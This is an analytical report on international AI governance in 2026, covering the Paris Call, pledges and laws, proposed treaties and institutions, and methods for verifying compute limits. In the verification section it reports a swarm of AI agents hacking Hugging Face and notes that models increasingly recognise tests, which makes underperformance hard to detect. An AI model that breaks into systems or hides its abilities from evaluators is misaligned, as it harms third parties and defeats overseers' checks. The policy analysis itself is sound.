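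On 9 November President Macron convened about fifty leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports the French presidency's claim that the text was the first of its kind to include commitments from companies. Companies had already made commitments in Seoul, but governments signed a separate statement there, whereas in Paris both signed the same text.

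Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the complete text, with three commitments:

1. Policymakers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, building on the work of the international evaluation network. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
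2. Each party accepts responsibility according to its role. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, support independent evaluation, and maintain ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law must make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, even across borders.
3. All of them will share warnings about serious incidents and work towards common definitions of those incidents. Governments will give whistleblowers a confidential way to report serious risks without retaliation.

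The reference to training and internal use is valuable, because a dangerous model can do harm before anyone releases it. But the commitment to maintain a way to shut a model down does not oblige a company to use it. Developers are to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a reluctant company could do little. The parties see value only in exploring whether a joint mechanism for incidents would help. They also promise to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this binds them only where such standards exist.

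The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). It also lists four civil society organisations, including SaferAI. The Dutch version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI and the civil society groups. Its nine countries are France and the eight others whose leaders ABC Color lists as taking part, so the Dutch government may have copied the list of participants. The three added countries could also have signed late, since the call remained open, but Stanciuc (2026) still counted six countries in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, written the evening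 after the Dutch version appeared.

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI, Amazon and Zhipu AI appear on neither list. All five had signed the Seoul commitments. Although governments signed the Paris Call, it therefore covers less of frontier AI development than the Seoul commitments did. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord.

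The French safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacks teeth. Stanciuc's report notes that it sets no shared risk limits, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* finds it unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The text supports these criticisms, since it contains no threshold at which a developer must stop, no deadline for the common framework and no penalty. A defender could answer that limits need agreed tests first, which the first commitment is meant to produce. That reply is fair if the signatories publish the framework within a year or so, but the text doesn't oblige them to.

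The versions also differ by one word, "verification". Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) says that the parties see an urgent need for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification", as does the Dutch text. The Canadian text omits verification from this list. The Canadian page seems to have gone up about an hour before the French one, so it may contain an earlier draft. The difference has little practical effect, because in the full Dutch text verification appears only in this introductory sentence and in none of the three commitments. But governments that later want to negotiate inspections would like to cite a text in which leading developers called verification urgent, and as long as the official versions disagree, a developer can say that it signed the one that omits the word.

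### Pledges and laws compared

Legislators have already turned parts of the pledges into legal duties. The EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law both use the kind of safety framework companies promised in Seoul.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Main duty | Who judges compliance | What a breach can bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework and keep risks below its thresholds | The company | Bad publicity |
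| White House Accord (2026) | 6 companies | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | Auditors and the company's own board | Bad publicity |
| Paris Call (2026) | At least 9 companies and 6 states | Disclosure, independent evaluation, means of shutdown | Nobody named | Bad publicity |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer the most capable models in the EU | Test models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, withdrawal of the model |
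| California's frontier AI law | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | State attorney general | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |

In 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that the Commission offers as a simple way to comply with the AI Act, but it must still comply with the Act. The size of the penalties also matters. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could face an EU fine of up to €900 million, which its directors would have to take seriously. California's $1 million fine would be negligible for the same company, though a public finding that it had broken the law might hurt it more.

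Unlike a pledge, California's law makes a company answerable for following its own framework and for misleading statements about it. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's revision of February 2026 would have been lawful under this rule. Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. In October, California created a process for approving AI auditors. Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act that would impose similar federal duties.

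Some developers say they want to be bound in this way. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI, and Anthropic published a proposal for binding American rules. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a government agency could block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and are also large businesses, for instance with more than $500 million in AI revenue. The proposal is consistent with the company's view that unilateral restraint is futile, since a law would restrain its American competitors too. Ferguson's suspicion has less force here than against an antitrust waiver because small companies would be exempt. However, a fast-growing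 challenger would become subject to the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks people are losing control of AI companies rather than the technology, and that governments need not wait for new instruments to act. Responding to the Finnish and Norwegian call in September, he argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate and that companies would carry on as before in the meantime, cash.ch reports. In his view, the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and the existing laws against computer intrusion, and by making developers liable for the damage they cause. He thinks the irresponsible conduct would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

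He is right about speed, at least where a suitable law exists. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. But it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so getting that power took more than five years, and many treaties take little longer. The threat of prison also addresses a weakness of fines, because a company can lose no more than it owns, but an executive can still face prison when the damage exceeds that amount.

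Existing law has gaps, however. American computer crime law mainly punishes people who break into a system intentionally, and a developer whose agent did so against its instructions would deny intending it. Liability applies after the damage is done, which suits a break-in but not a catastrophe after which no lawsuit would be possible. European law may not cover a model that an American or Chinese company uses only inside its own laboratories in its home country. None of these laws limits how capable a model may become.

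National enforcement also does not reduce the rivalry between states. If the United States punished careless developers severely, Americans would be safer from their own companies, but China would learn little about whether a secret US government programme was just as careful. The United States would have the same doubt about China. Each government could also relax its own law if it feared falling behind, as Anthropic did with its pledge.

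## What would the proposed new institutions do?

National laws and company pledges leave rival states unsure whether they can trust one another, so researchers have proposed international bodies that would bind states and, through them, developers. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 such proposals and sorts them into seven models by what the institution would do. The table lists these models and adds the main good each would supply.

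| What the institution does | Good it would mainly supply | Proposal for AI | Similar body today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds scientific consensus | Knowledge of the dangers | Commission on Frontier AI | UN climate panel |
| Builds political consensus | Groundwork for the other goods | International Agency for AI | G20 |
| Coordinates national rules | Adoption of safety methods | Advanced AI Governance Organization | International Civil Aviation Organization |
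| Enforces limits | Restraint | An "IAEA for AI" | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Calms crises and responds to emergencies | Warnings and stability | Geotechnology Stability Board | Financial Stability Board |
| Runs joint research | Safety research | AI Safety Project | CERN |
| Distributes benefits | Access to AI, a club good | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which funds vaccines |

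*International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes the Commission, the Governance Organization, the Safety Project and the Collaborative, and also rates eight functions against four aims. It rates only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips as clearly helping to manage rivalry between states. It rates building scientific consensus as not helping, which seems too strict, because bringing rivals' estimates of the risk closer together can also ease a race.

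The International AI Safety Report, the UN panel and the summits are already rough versions of the scientific and political models. No institution yet limits frontier development or trains frontier models on behalf of many countries.

### An atomic agency or an aviation agency?

The most popular precedent is the IAEA. Sam Altman of OpenAI and others have called for an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how widely a developer deploys a model. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman also proposes that an agency trace "rogue" AI to whoever was responsible for it and warn governments of emergencies.

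Maas and Villalobos collect several objections from critics to comparing an AI agency with the IAEA. One is that the IAEA existed for forty years before it gained wider inspection powers in 1997, and an AI agency that developed as slowly would be much too late. Another is that regulating AI indiscriminately would be like regulating nuclear fission itself. This is a fair objection to blanket rules, but a weaker one to limits on a few of the largest models.

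Robert Trager and others propose something closer to aviation. Their International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies:

1. The organisation sets safety standards.
2. Each country regulates its own developers.
3. The organisation checks whether the country's regulation meets the standards.
4. Certified countries put up trade barriers against AI products from uncertified ones, including products that merely contain such AI.

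*International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites as a precedent states that close their airspace to flights from places without aviation certification. Developers' secrets would stay with their own national regulator, which makes the scheme easier to accept than foreign inspectors. But this also means the United States and China would each have to trust the other's regulator, so the scheme is better suited to spreading safety methods among many countries than to securing restraint between those two.

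### A pause that depends on an audit

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose what they call a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would work in four steps:

1. A developer wants to train a model with more than an agreed amount of compute.
2. Auditors examine the model, the developer's information security and the way it manages risk.
3. An international network of AI safety institutes judges the results.
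4. If the risks are unacceptable, the network can order the developer to pause.

The trigger is compute because inspectors can count it, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Proposed thresholds vary widely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a global moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scholefield and colleagues give its threshold as 10²¹ FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

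Private auditors could run routine tests, using a model as a customer would. Tests for the most serious dangers may require access to the model's inner workings, so some researchers would reserve these tests for public institutes whose staff have security clearance. Auditors of a company's risk management could copy the IAEA, which visits nuclear plants and interviews staff about their attitudes to safety.

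The difficult step is judging from the test results whether a model is safe enough. The UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe, and the researcher Luca Righetti points out that such tests do not prove danger either. A model that cannot answer questions about biology probably won't help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may still be of little use to a novice. The outcome of many audits would therefore depend on who has the burden of proof. Institutes that had to prove danger would seldom order a pause. Miotti and Wasil prefer that developers prove safety, but then almost every large model would have to wait, because nobody can yet explain how such a model reaches its conclusions. A workable compromise is the "safety case", in which the developer sets out the hazards and argues from evidence that the risk stays below a limit the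 regulator has set.

The network's voting rule would matter just as much. In a hypothetical network of ten institutes that judge independently, each has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of mistaking a safe one for dangerous.

| Votes needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One | Over 99.9% | 65% |
| Six | 85% | Under 0.1% |
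| Ten | 3% | Almost none |

Majority voting works best here, but real institutes share their methods, so a model that deceived one would probably deceive several. The institutes would also have unequal access to models. Scholefield and colleagues cite the view that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, in which case the others would have to accept its results. The American institute, for example, would then know more about American models than the other institutes voting on them.

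A state that joined would give up the final say over its own developers, and in return its rivals' developers would face the same audits. Self-interested governments that disagree about the risk would each have a reason to join. An optimistic government expects the models to pass, so it expects to lose little by signing, while a pessimistic one gains a way to slow its rivals. The difficulty comes when a valuable model fails and the optimistic government has to choose between obeying and leaving. Membership is also a problem, since China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese institutions did similar work between them.

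### A ban led by two states

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a far stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe before building it. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

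The draft measures computer clusters against the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A developer would face these rules:

1. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a facility that its government has declared to the treaty's technical body. Owners may keep their chips and use them remotely.
2. Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without asking.
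3. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must both agree in writing before training starts.
4. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden. For further training of models that predate the treaty, the limit is 10²³. The technical body may make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

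The ban would apply well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The two would also pay the whole budget, so other countries would get the protection for free, as in Olson's privileged group. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, is a special case because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

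One refusal is enough to stop a training run, so disagreement leads to caution. But inspecting a suspected secret site also requires consensus on the Council, as does finding that someone has broken the treaty. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own soil. The IAEA has the same problem with the Security Council. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having the two countries each run their own intelligence effort, with full access to the technical body's information. Each could then catch the other cheating, even if they could not agree on a finding.

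### Limits that age

Any fixed limit on compute weakens as researchers find better ways to train models. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit to hold ability constant, and an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would reach the limit sooner each year.

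| Years after signing | Limit that holds ability constant (FLOP) | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After about four years, the ban would start at roughly the current upper limit for unsupervised training, and small unmonitored clusters could do what the treaty forbids.

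One reply is to revise the limit often. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest a review every couple of months. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless both Council members approve it, so either member could let a necessary reduction expire.

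The other reply is to slow the research itself. MIRI's draft forbids work that makes general AI models more capable or cheaper to train, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, partly because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. Their argument is sound if the aim is to stop progress for decades. A treaty meant to delay progress by only a few years could perhaps rely on frequent revisions instead.

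The research ban would also be the hardest part for an open society to accept, because it would restrict what scientists may study and publish. It could block safety research that overlaps with capabilities research.

### Why would either power sign?

The United States would give up its technological lead, and both powers would have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres. A state that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

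Scher and colleagues think a government would accept all this if it believed that superintelligence carried even a 10% risk of human extinction. They say the treaty has to cover every country because neither the United States nor China could get the same protection by pausing alone, or even together. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

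The argument depends on leaders sharing that belief, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but they sketch a gradual route towards it. The two powers would begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to attack vital infrastructure with AI. They would then set up secure channels, tell each other once a year about their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate and test binding limits only after taking these steps. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is an early step on this route, but neither government has promised the disclosures that would go with it.

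Delay also makes the design less adequate. The design controls training but largely leaves the use of existing models alone, on the assumption that they are not yet catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model is that dangerous, or can do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would have to control its use as well. Developers have trained much more capable models since the proposal was written.

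### One laboratory for everyone

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for two different projects. The German computer scientist Philipp Slusallek wants an open scientific collaboration whose members share data and results freely. LAION, a group that promotes open AI research, has called for a shared facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Neither plan would stop anyone from building frontier models elsewhere.

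The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be a monopoly. Maas and Villalobos describe Andrea Miotti's plan for the only advanced AI facility in the world. It has three steps:

1. States forbid everyone else to train models above a set amount of compute, which Scholefield and colleagues give as 10²⁴ FLOP in one version.
2. The consortium develops more powerful models in a single secure facility and puts safety research first.
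3. It shares a breakthrough with the outside world only after showing that it is safe.

A related draft by Tolga Bilge adds a cap on training compute. A Joint AI Safety Laboratory would be the only place to train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers would have to give up their largest training runs, and states would give up national frontier programmes, whether private or military. In return, the race would end. A joint project could give each power the half share it gets in the race game when both are careful, with no rival to rush against, provided nobody was running a secret project. Unlike MIRI's ban, it would also allow continued progress. A government that wants the benefits of more powerful AI, and fears mainly that a rival will get them first, has more reason to join a consortium than to accept a halt.

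Agreeing on how to divide votes would be much harder than at CERN, where each member has one. Under that rule, the United States and China would together have two votes out of twenty in a consortium of twenty states, and neither is likely to accept so little control over the most valuable technology in the world. If votes were proportional to funding, poorer members would have almost no influence. If both powers could veto the release of each model, either could block a useful medical system for everyone to deny it to its rival.

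The main objection to such a project is that it concentrates power. Critics of central control argue that it would favour companies that are already strong and criminals willing to steal a model. Scher and colleagues answer a similar charge against their own treaty by arguing that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, perhaps one to ten people will control it. This reply works for a ban, under which nobody has a superintelligence, but it is weaker for MAGIC because the consortium would build the system that people fear someone might seize.

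The country hosting the laboratory would be best placed to seize it, because its police and soldiers would be nearby. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* recommends that a research project divide sensitive information among its staff and limit access to its models. This would make theft harder but would not stop a host government. Permanent shutdown switches might help more. Scher and colleagues suggest, for another purpose, that American and Chinese officials could install them in each other's chip clusters, letting either side disable the clusters. If the laboratory's chips had such switches, a host that seized the building might be left with useless machines.

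The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent. The United States proposed it in 1946 to give an international authority a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities, but governments never adopted it. Daniel Dewey, who suggested a similar monopoly for AI, admitted that it might be politically impossible.

The AI Safety Project is a more modest alternative in which states, companies and civil society would do research only on safety. It would need access to developers' models, which they might refuse for fear of leaks, and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. Two critics, Kaushik and Korda, add that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, whereas AI safety researchers disagree about what they are trying to achieve. That is a reason to avoid a single large programme, but a shared fund could support several competing approaches.

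### Rules without a vote

Most countries have no frontier developer, and these designs ask them to accept limits on a technology that they hope will make them richer. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China make all the decisions. Other countries may recommend amendments and attend review conferences every three years, and the Council may invite some of them to its debates. Scher and colleagues expect these countries to join once they understand the danger, with access to AI infrastructure as an incentive and sanctions for those that refuse.

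This resembles the unequal bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, except that the two leading powers would stop too. The draft therefore distributes duties more fairly than the nuclear treaty, though it gives other states very little say. Scher and colleagues reply that the Council can expand and that a small one can act faster. Both points are true, but expansion would need the consent of the two members whose power it would reduce.

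Another proposed institution, the Frontier AI Collaborative in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, would share the benefits of advanced AI. It would pool money from governments and development programmes, buy or build advanced systems, and offer them at fair prices with training and local support. Countries might get access only if they accepted safety rules. The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank is based on a similar idea, since it lets countries run reactors without enriching their own uranium.

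According to Maas and Villalobos, Stafford and Trager's "Hopeless Laggard effect" explains when a deal of this kind benefits both sides. A country with a 5% chance of winning a prize worth 100 can expect 5 from racing, so it would do better with a guaranteed share of 10. The leader would keep 90 instead of an expected 95, but it would still gain overall if a disaster would set it back 500 and the deal made that disaster more than one percentage point less likely. A rival with a 45% chance of winning would want at least 45. Benefit-sharing is therefore a promising way to bring in countries far behind the frontier, but China would want a much larger share.

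Sharing AI systems can also defeat its purpose, because the most useful systems are general, and a body that spread them widely might also spread the means to misuse them. In many countries, the lack of electricity, internet connections and trained people is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a model. Michael Veale and others warn of a "paradox of participation", in which poorer countries get seats at meetings without the resources or reforms that would give them influence. As with other benefits, access that begins when a country joins would be more convincing than a promise of access after the AI race is over.

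### One central body or many?

A single organisation could set one threshold, recognise one kind of audit and give every country the same answer about a model. Developers would have fewer chances to move to the most lenient regime. In a later paper, Villalobos and Maas warn that separate treaties on each AI problem could fragment international law.

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, whose 2024 paper Scholefield and colleagues summarise, think one comprehensive institution is unrealistic because great-power rivalry is too strong, treaties take too long, and the United States, China and the EU regulate too differently. They expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and no single one in charge. Climate policy works this way, through treaties, scientific panels, UN agencies, small groups of states and business coalitions. Maas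 and Villalobos observe two trends that also favour this approach: states increasingly extend existing bodies rather than found new ones, and the United States has moved towards non-binding agreements.

Whether one institution or several would work better depends on the good they provide. Several bodies can each add to safety research, and a warning system that covers thirty countries is useful even if a separate one covers the rest. If one body fails or a government leaves it, the others continue. Restraint is different because a developer can avoid it through a single gap in the rules. Two overlapping agreements that both omit the same capable state would protect nobody from it. Restraint needs a common rule for everyone near the frontier, though an agreement among very few parties could provide one.

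Some evidence supports keeping technical work separate from politics. A study that Maas and Villalobos cite found that American and Chinese experts readily cooperate on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to do so on ethical ones. A body that only decided how to count compute or run a test might keep working through a dispute that would stop a body in charge of everything.

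A framework convention lies between the two positions. States first agree on a general aim and a procedure, then add detailed protocols as knowledge and political support grow, as they did on climate change. Because states may sign the general agreement and never agree on the protocols, Villalobos and Maas propose listing the protocols and their deadlines at the start. Even Scher and colleagues, who wrote a complete treaty, expect its parts to end up in separate agreements, just as the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the American-Soviet arms treaties each cover part of the work on nuclear weapons.

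### What the proposals of 2026 leave out

In September 2026, Finland, Norway and their partners asked UN members to explore an institution that would combine several of the seven models. If an AI model crossed a capability threshold, states would meet, whereas the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require an audit that could end in a pause. The proposal from Finland, Norway and their partners leaves the hardest question, who can order a halt, to later negotiations.

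China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization comes closest to the Frontier AI Collaborative, without the condition that members accept limits on dangerous development.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would let an American agency block models. Its rules would start at ten times the compute at which MIRI would ban training altogether. Both that proposal and the plan Dario Amodei published in September would let frontier work continue under supervision, which is the main difference between what developers have offered and what MIRI wants.

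The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, which counts against a UN agency or a network of institutes that could outvote the United States. MIRI's treaty best meets this objection, because nobody on its two-member Council could overrule the United States. However, it would also cost the most, and Trump objects to cost as well.

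## Could anyone check that the parties comply?

The United States could still refuse to sign a treaty under which nobody can overrule it, because it would not know whether China was keeping the rules. China would have the same worry about the United States. Verification means gathering the evidence each side needs to judge the other's compliance, and how hard this is depends first on what the rules require.

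Some rules are worded so that an inspector would have nothing to check. In the White House Accord, the signatories "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls. In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire), a writer whose team negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise.

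### Four rules to check

Suppose a treaty has four clearer rules. Developers must keep every training run below a limit, test each model before release and report serious incidents, and states must declare every large data centre.

Inspectors can check the training limit fairly easily at a site they can enter, because training uses a physical resource. The amount of computation is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time.

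To check the testing rule, an inspector has to confirm that somebody ran the tests, that they tested the same model the company released, and that the model performed as well as it could. Records can confirm the first and technical proof might confirm the second, but nobody can yet confirm the third, because models have become better at recognising tests. Inspectors also need access. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service, but that Chinese rules don't give outside evaluators ongoing access inside a developer. American regulation doesn't either, so embedded evaluators in the US depend on company promises.

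A government can report only the incidents it knows about. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* notes that no US federal law requires developers to tell the government about safety incidents. In China, many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. Either government could therefore miss an incident and truthfully say it knew of none.

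Victims disclose some incidents. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's incident report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. An incident that stays inside a laboratory has no outside victim, so other countries would learn of it only from staff or from records that the company could not alter.

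The rule on data centres is the hardest to check, because inspectors have to show that something does not exist. Before the Gulf War, nuclear inspectors in Iraq saw only what the government had declared.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND that had not yet been through peer review, divide the checking of large-scale computing into four tasks:

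1. Confirm that developers really did the computing they declared.
2. Confirm that the declared computing obeyed the rules.
3. Confirm that known data centres did no large undeclared work.
4. Confirm that nobody has a large hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many places.

A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations, 90% of breaches in declared work and 85% of undeclared work at known sites, but only 30% of hidden sites, their chance of catching a determined cheat is about 30%. Better records at declared sites would not raise that chance. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that the proposals concentrate on monitoring known sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification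 to fail as dangerous models need less compute.

### The main methods

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts verification methods by how much cooperation they need from the suspected state. Satellites need none, inspectors need permission to enter, and monitoring devices in chips need rules about hardware.

| Method | What it can reveal | What secrets it exposes | How mature it is |
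|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Who owns the chips and where they are | The size and location of a state's computing stock | Feasible for new chips, with large gaps for old ones |
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres | Little beyond location and size | Satellites work now for large sites; power records need the utility's help |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present and switched on | Building layout and security | Long used in arms control |
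| Re-running recorded computation | Whether a declared run produced the declared model | Code, data and model weights, unless a secure site does the work | Research stage |
| Devices beside chips | Data traffic and power use | Potentially whatever passes between chips | Designs and early research |
| Features built into chips | What code and data a chip used | Potentially the same code and data | Some exist, but attackers can probably defeat them |
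| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know | Anything that staff know | Ready now, with uncertain results |

### A training run in chips and megawatts

One chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need almost 8,000 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they draw about 40 megawatts (MW).

These assumptions are reasonable for Nvidia's H100. It can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 40% of that is a plausible average for a large run. The chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts, and its share of the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per chip, which would reduce the total to 29 MW. Newer chips do more computation per watt. If a chip were twice as fast and drew 50% more power, the run would need about 14,500 chips and 30 MW.

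Satellites can find a site of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, because data centres above that size have cooling equipment unusual for such small buildings, while smaller ones use much the same equipment as hospitals and hotels. The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better, though a state that hides a site makes their job harder.

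Power companies could look for customers that draw a large, steady load day and night, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories do that too. The number of sites to check also grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

Four of the compared treaty proposals set an absolute limit on training. The table shows each limit as an amount of hardware, using the example's assumptions.

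| Training limit (FLOP) | H100s for a 100-day run | Power | Proposals with this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 405 MW | 2 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 MW | None |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | 1 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | 1 |

Satellites could therefore help enforce the two loosest limits but not the two strictest. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the strictest limit, so it has to rely much more on tracking chips.

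As algorithms improve, reaching a given level of ability takes less compute, and so fewer chips and less power. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take a ninth of that after two years, or about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW. The training run would drop below 10 MW after fifteen months. The rate is uncertain, but even at half that speed the run would become too small for satellites to detect within three years.

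Distributed training weakens satellite searches further. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's main report on the subject, deliberately assumes that developers will be able to train one model across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. If they can, a treaty has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

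Chips are easier to track than buildings, at least when they are new. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. A treaty body could register each chip at the factory and later inspect a random sample. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

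Such a sample tests only the register's entries, so it cannot reveal chips that nobody registered. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but had matched only 15% of the total to a specific site. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would still have no known owner after a thorough search. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could support more than thirty runs like the example at once. Most may belong to small, law-abiding firms, but the parties to a treaty that began tomorrow could not assume so.

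### Inside a known data centre

Inspectors who can enter a site can count the chips, compare serial numbers and install tamper-proof cameras, but none of this shows what the chips are computing. If the parties cannot agree on what is being computed, they can cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort because both sides can confirm that a building's power is off.

To find out what a run did, inspectors could repeat parts of it:

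1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, together with the code and data used in between.
2. The inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
3. On computers that both sides trust, they start from one saved copy, repeat the training and compare the result with the next copy.

If 5% of the intervals were false, 50 checks would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.5% were false, the chance would be 22%. The method is much better at exposing a largely invented record than a small departure from a true one. Chips also do not repeat every calculation exactly, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match, and Baker and colleagues want further tests for fabricated records.

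A successful re-run shows that the declared work happened, but the site may also have done other work. To check for this, inspectors could use sensors to measure the chips' power use and compare it with what the declared work should have needed. Even a 5% error over 100 days at the 29,000-chip site would leave 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained. That is harmless under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is five times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

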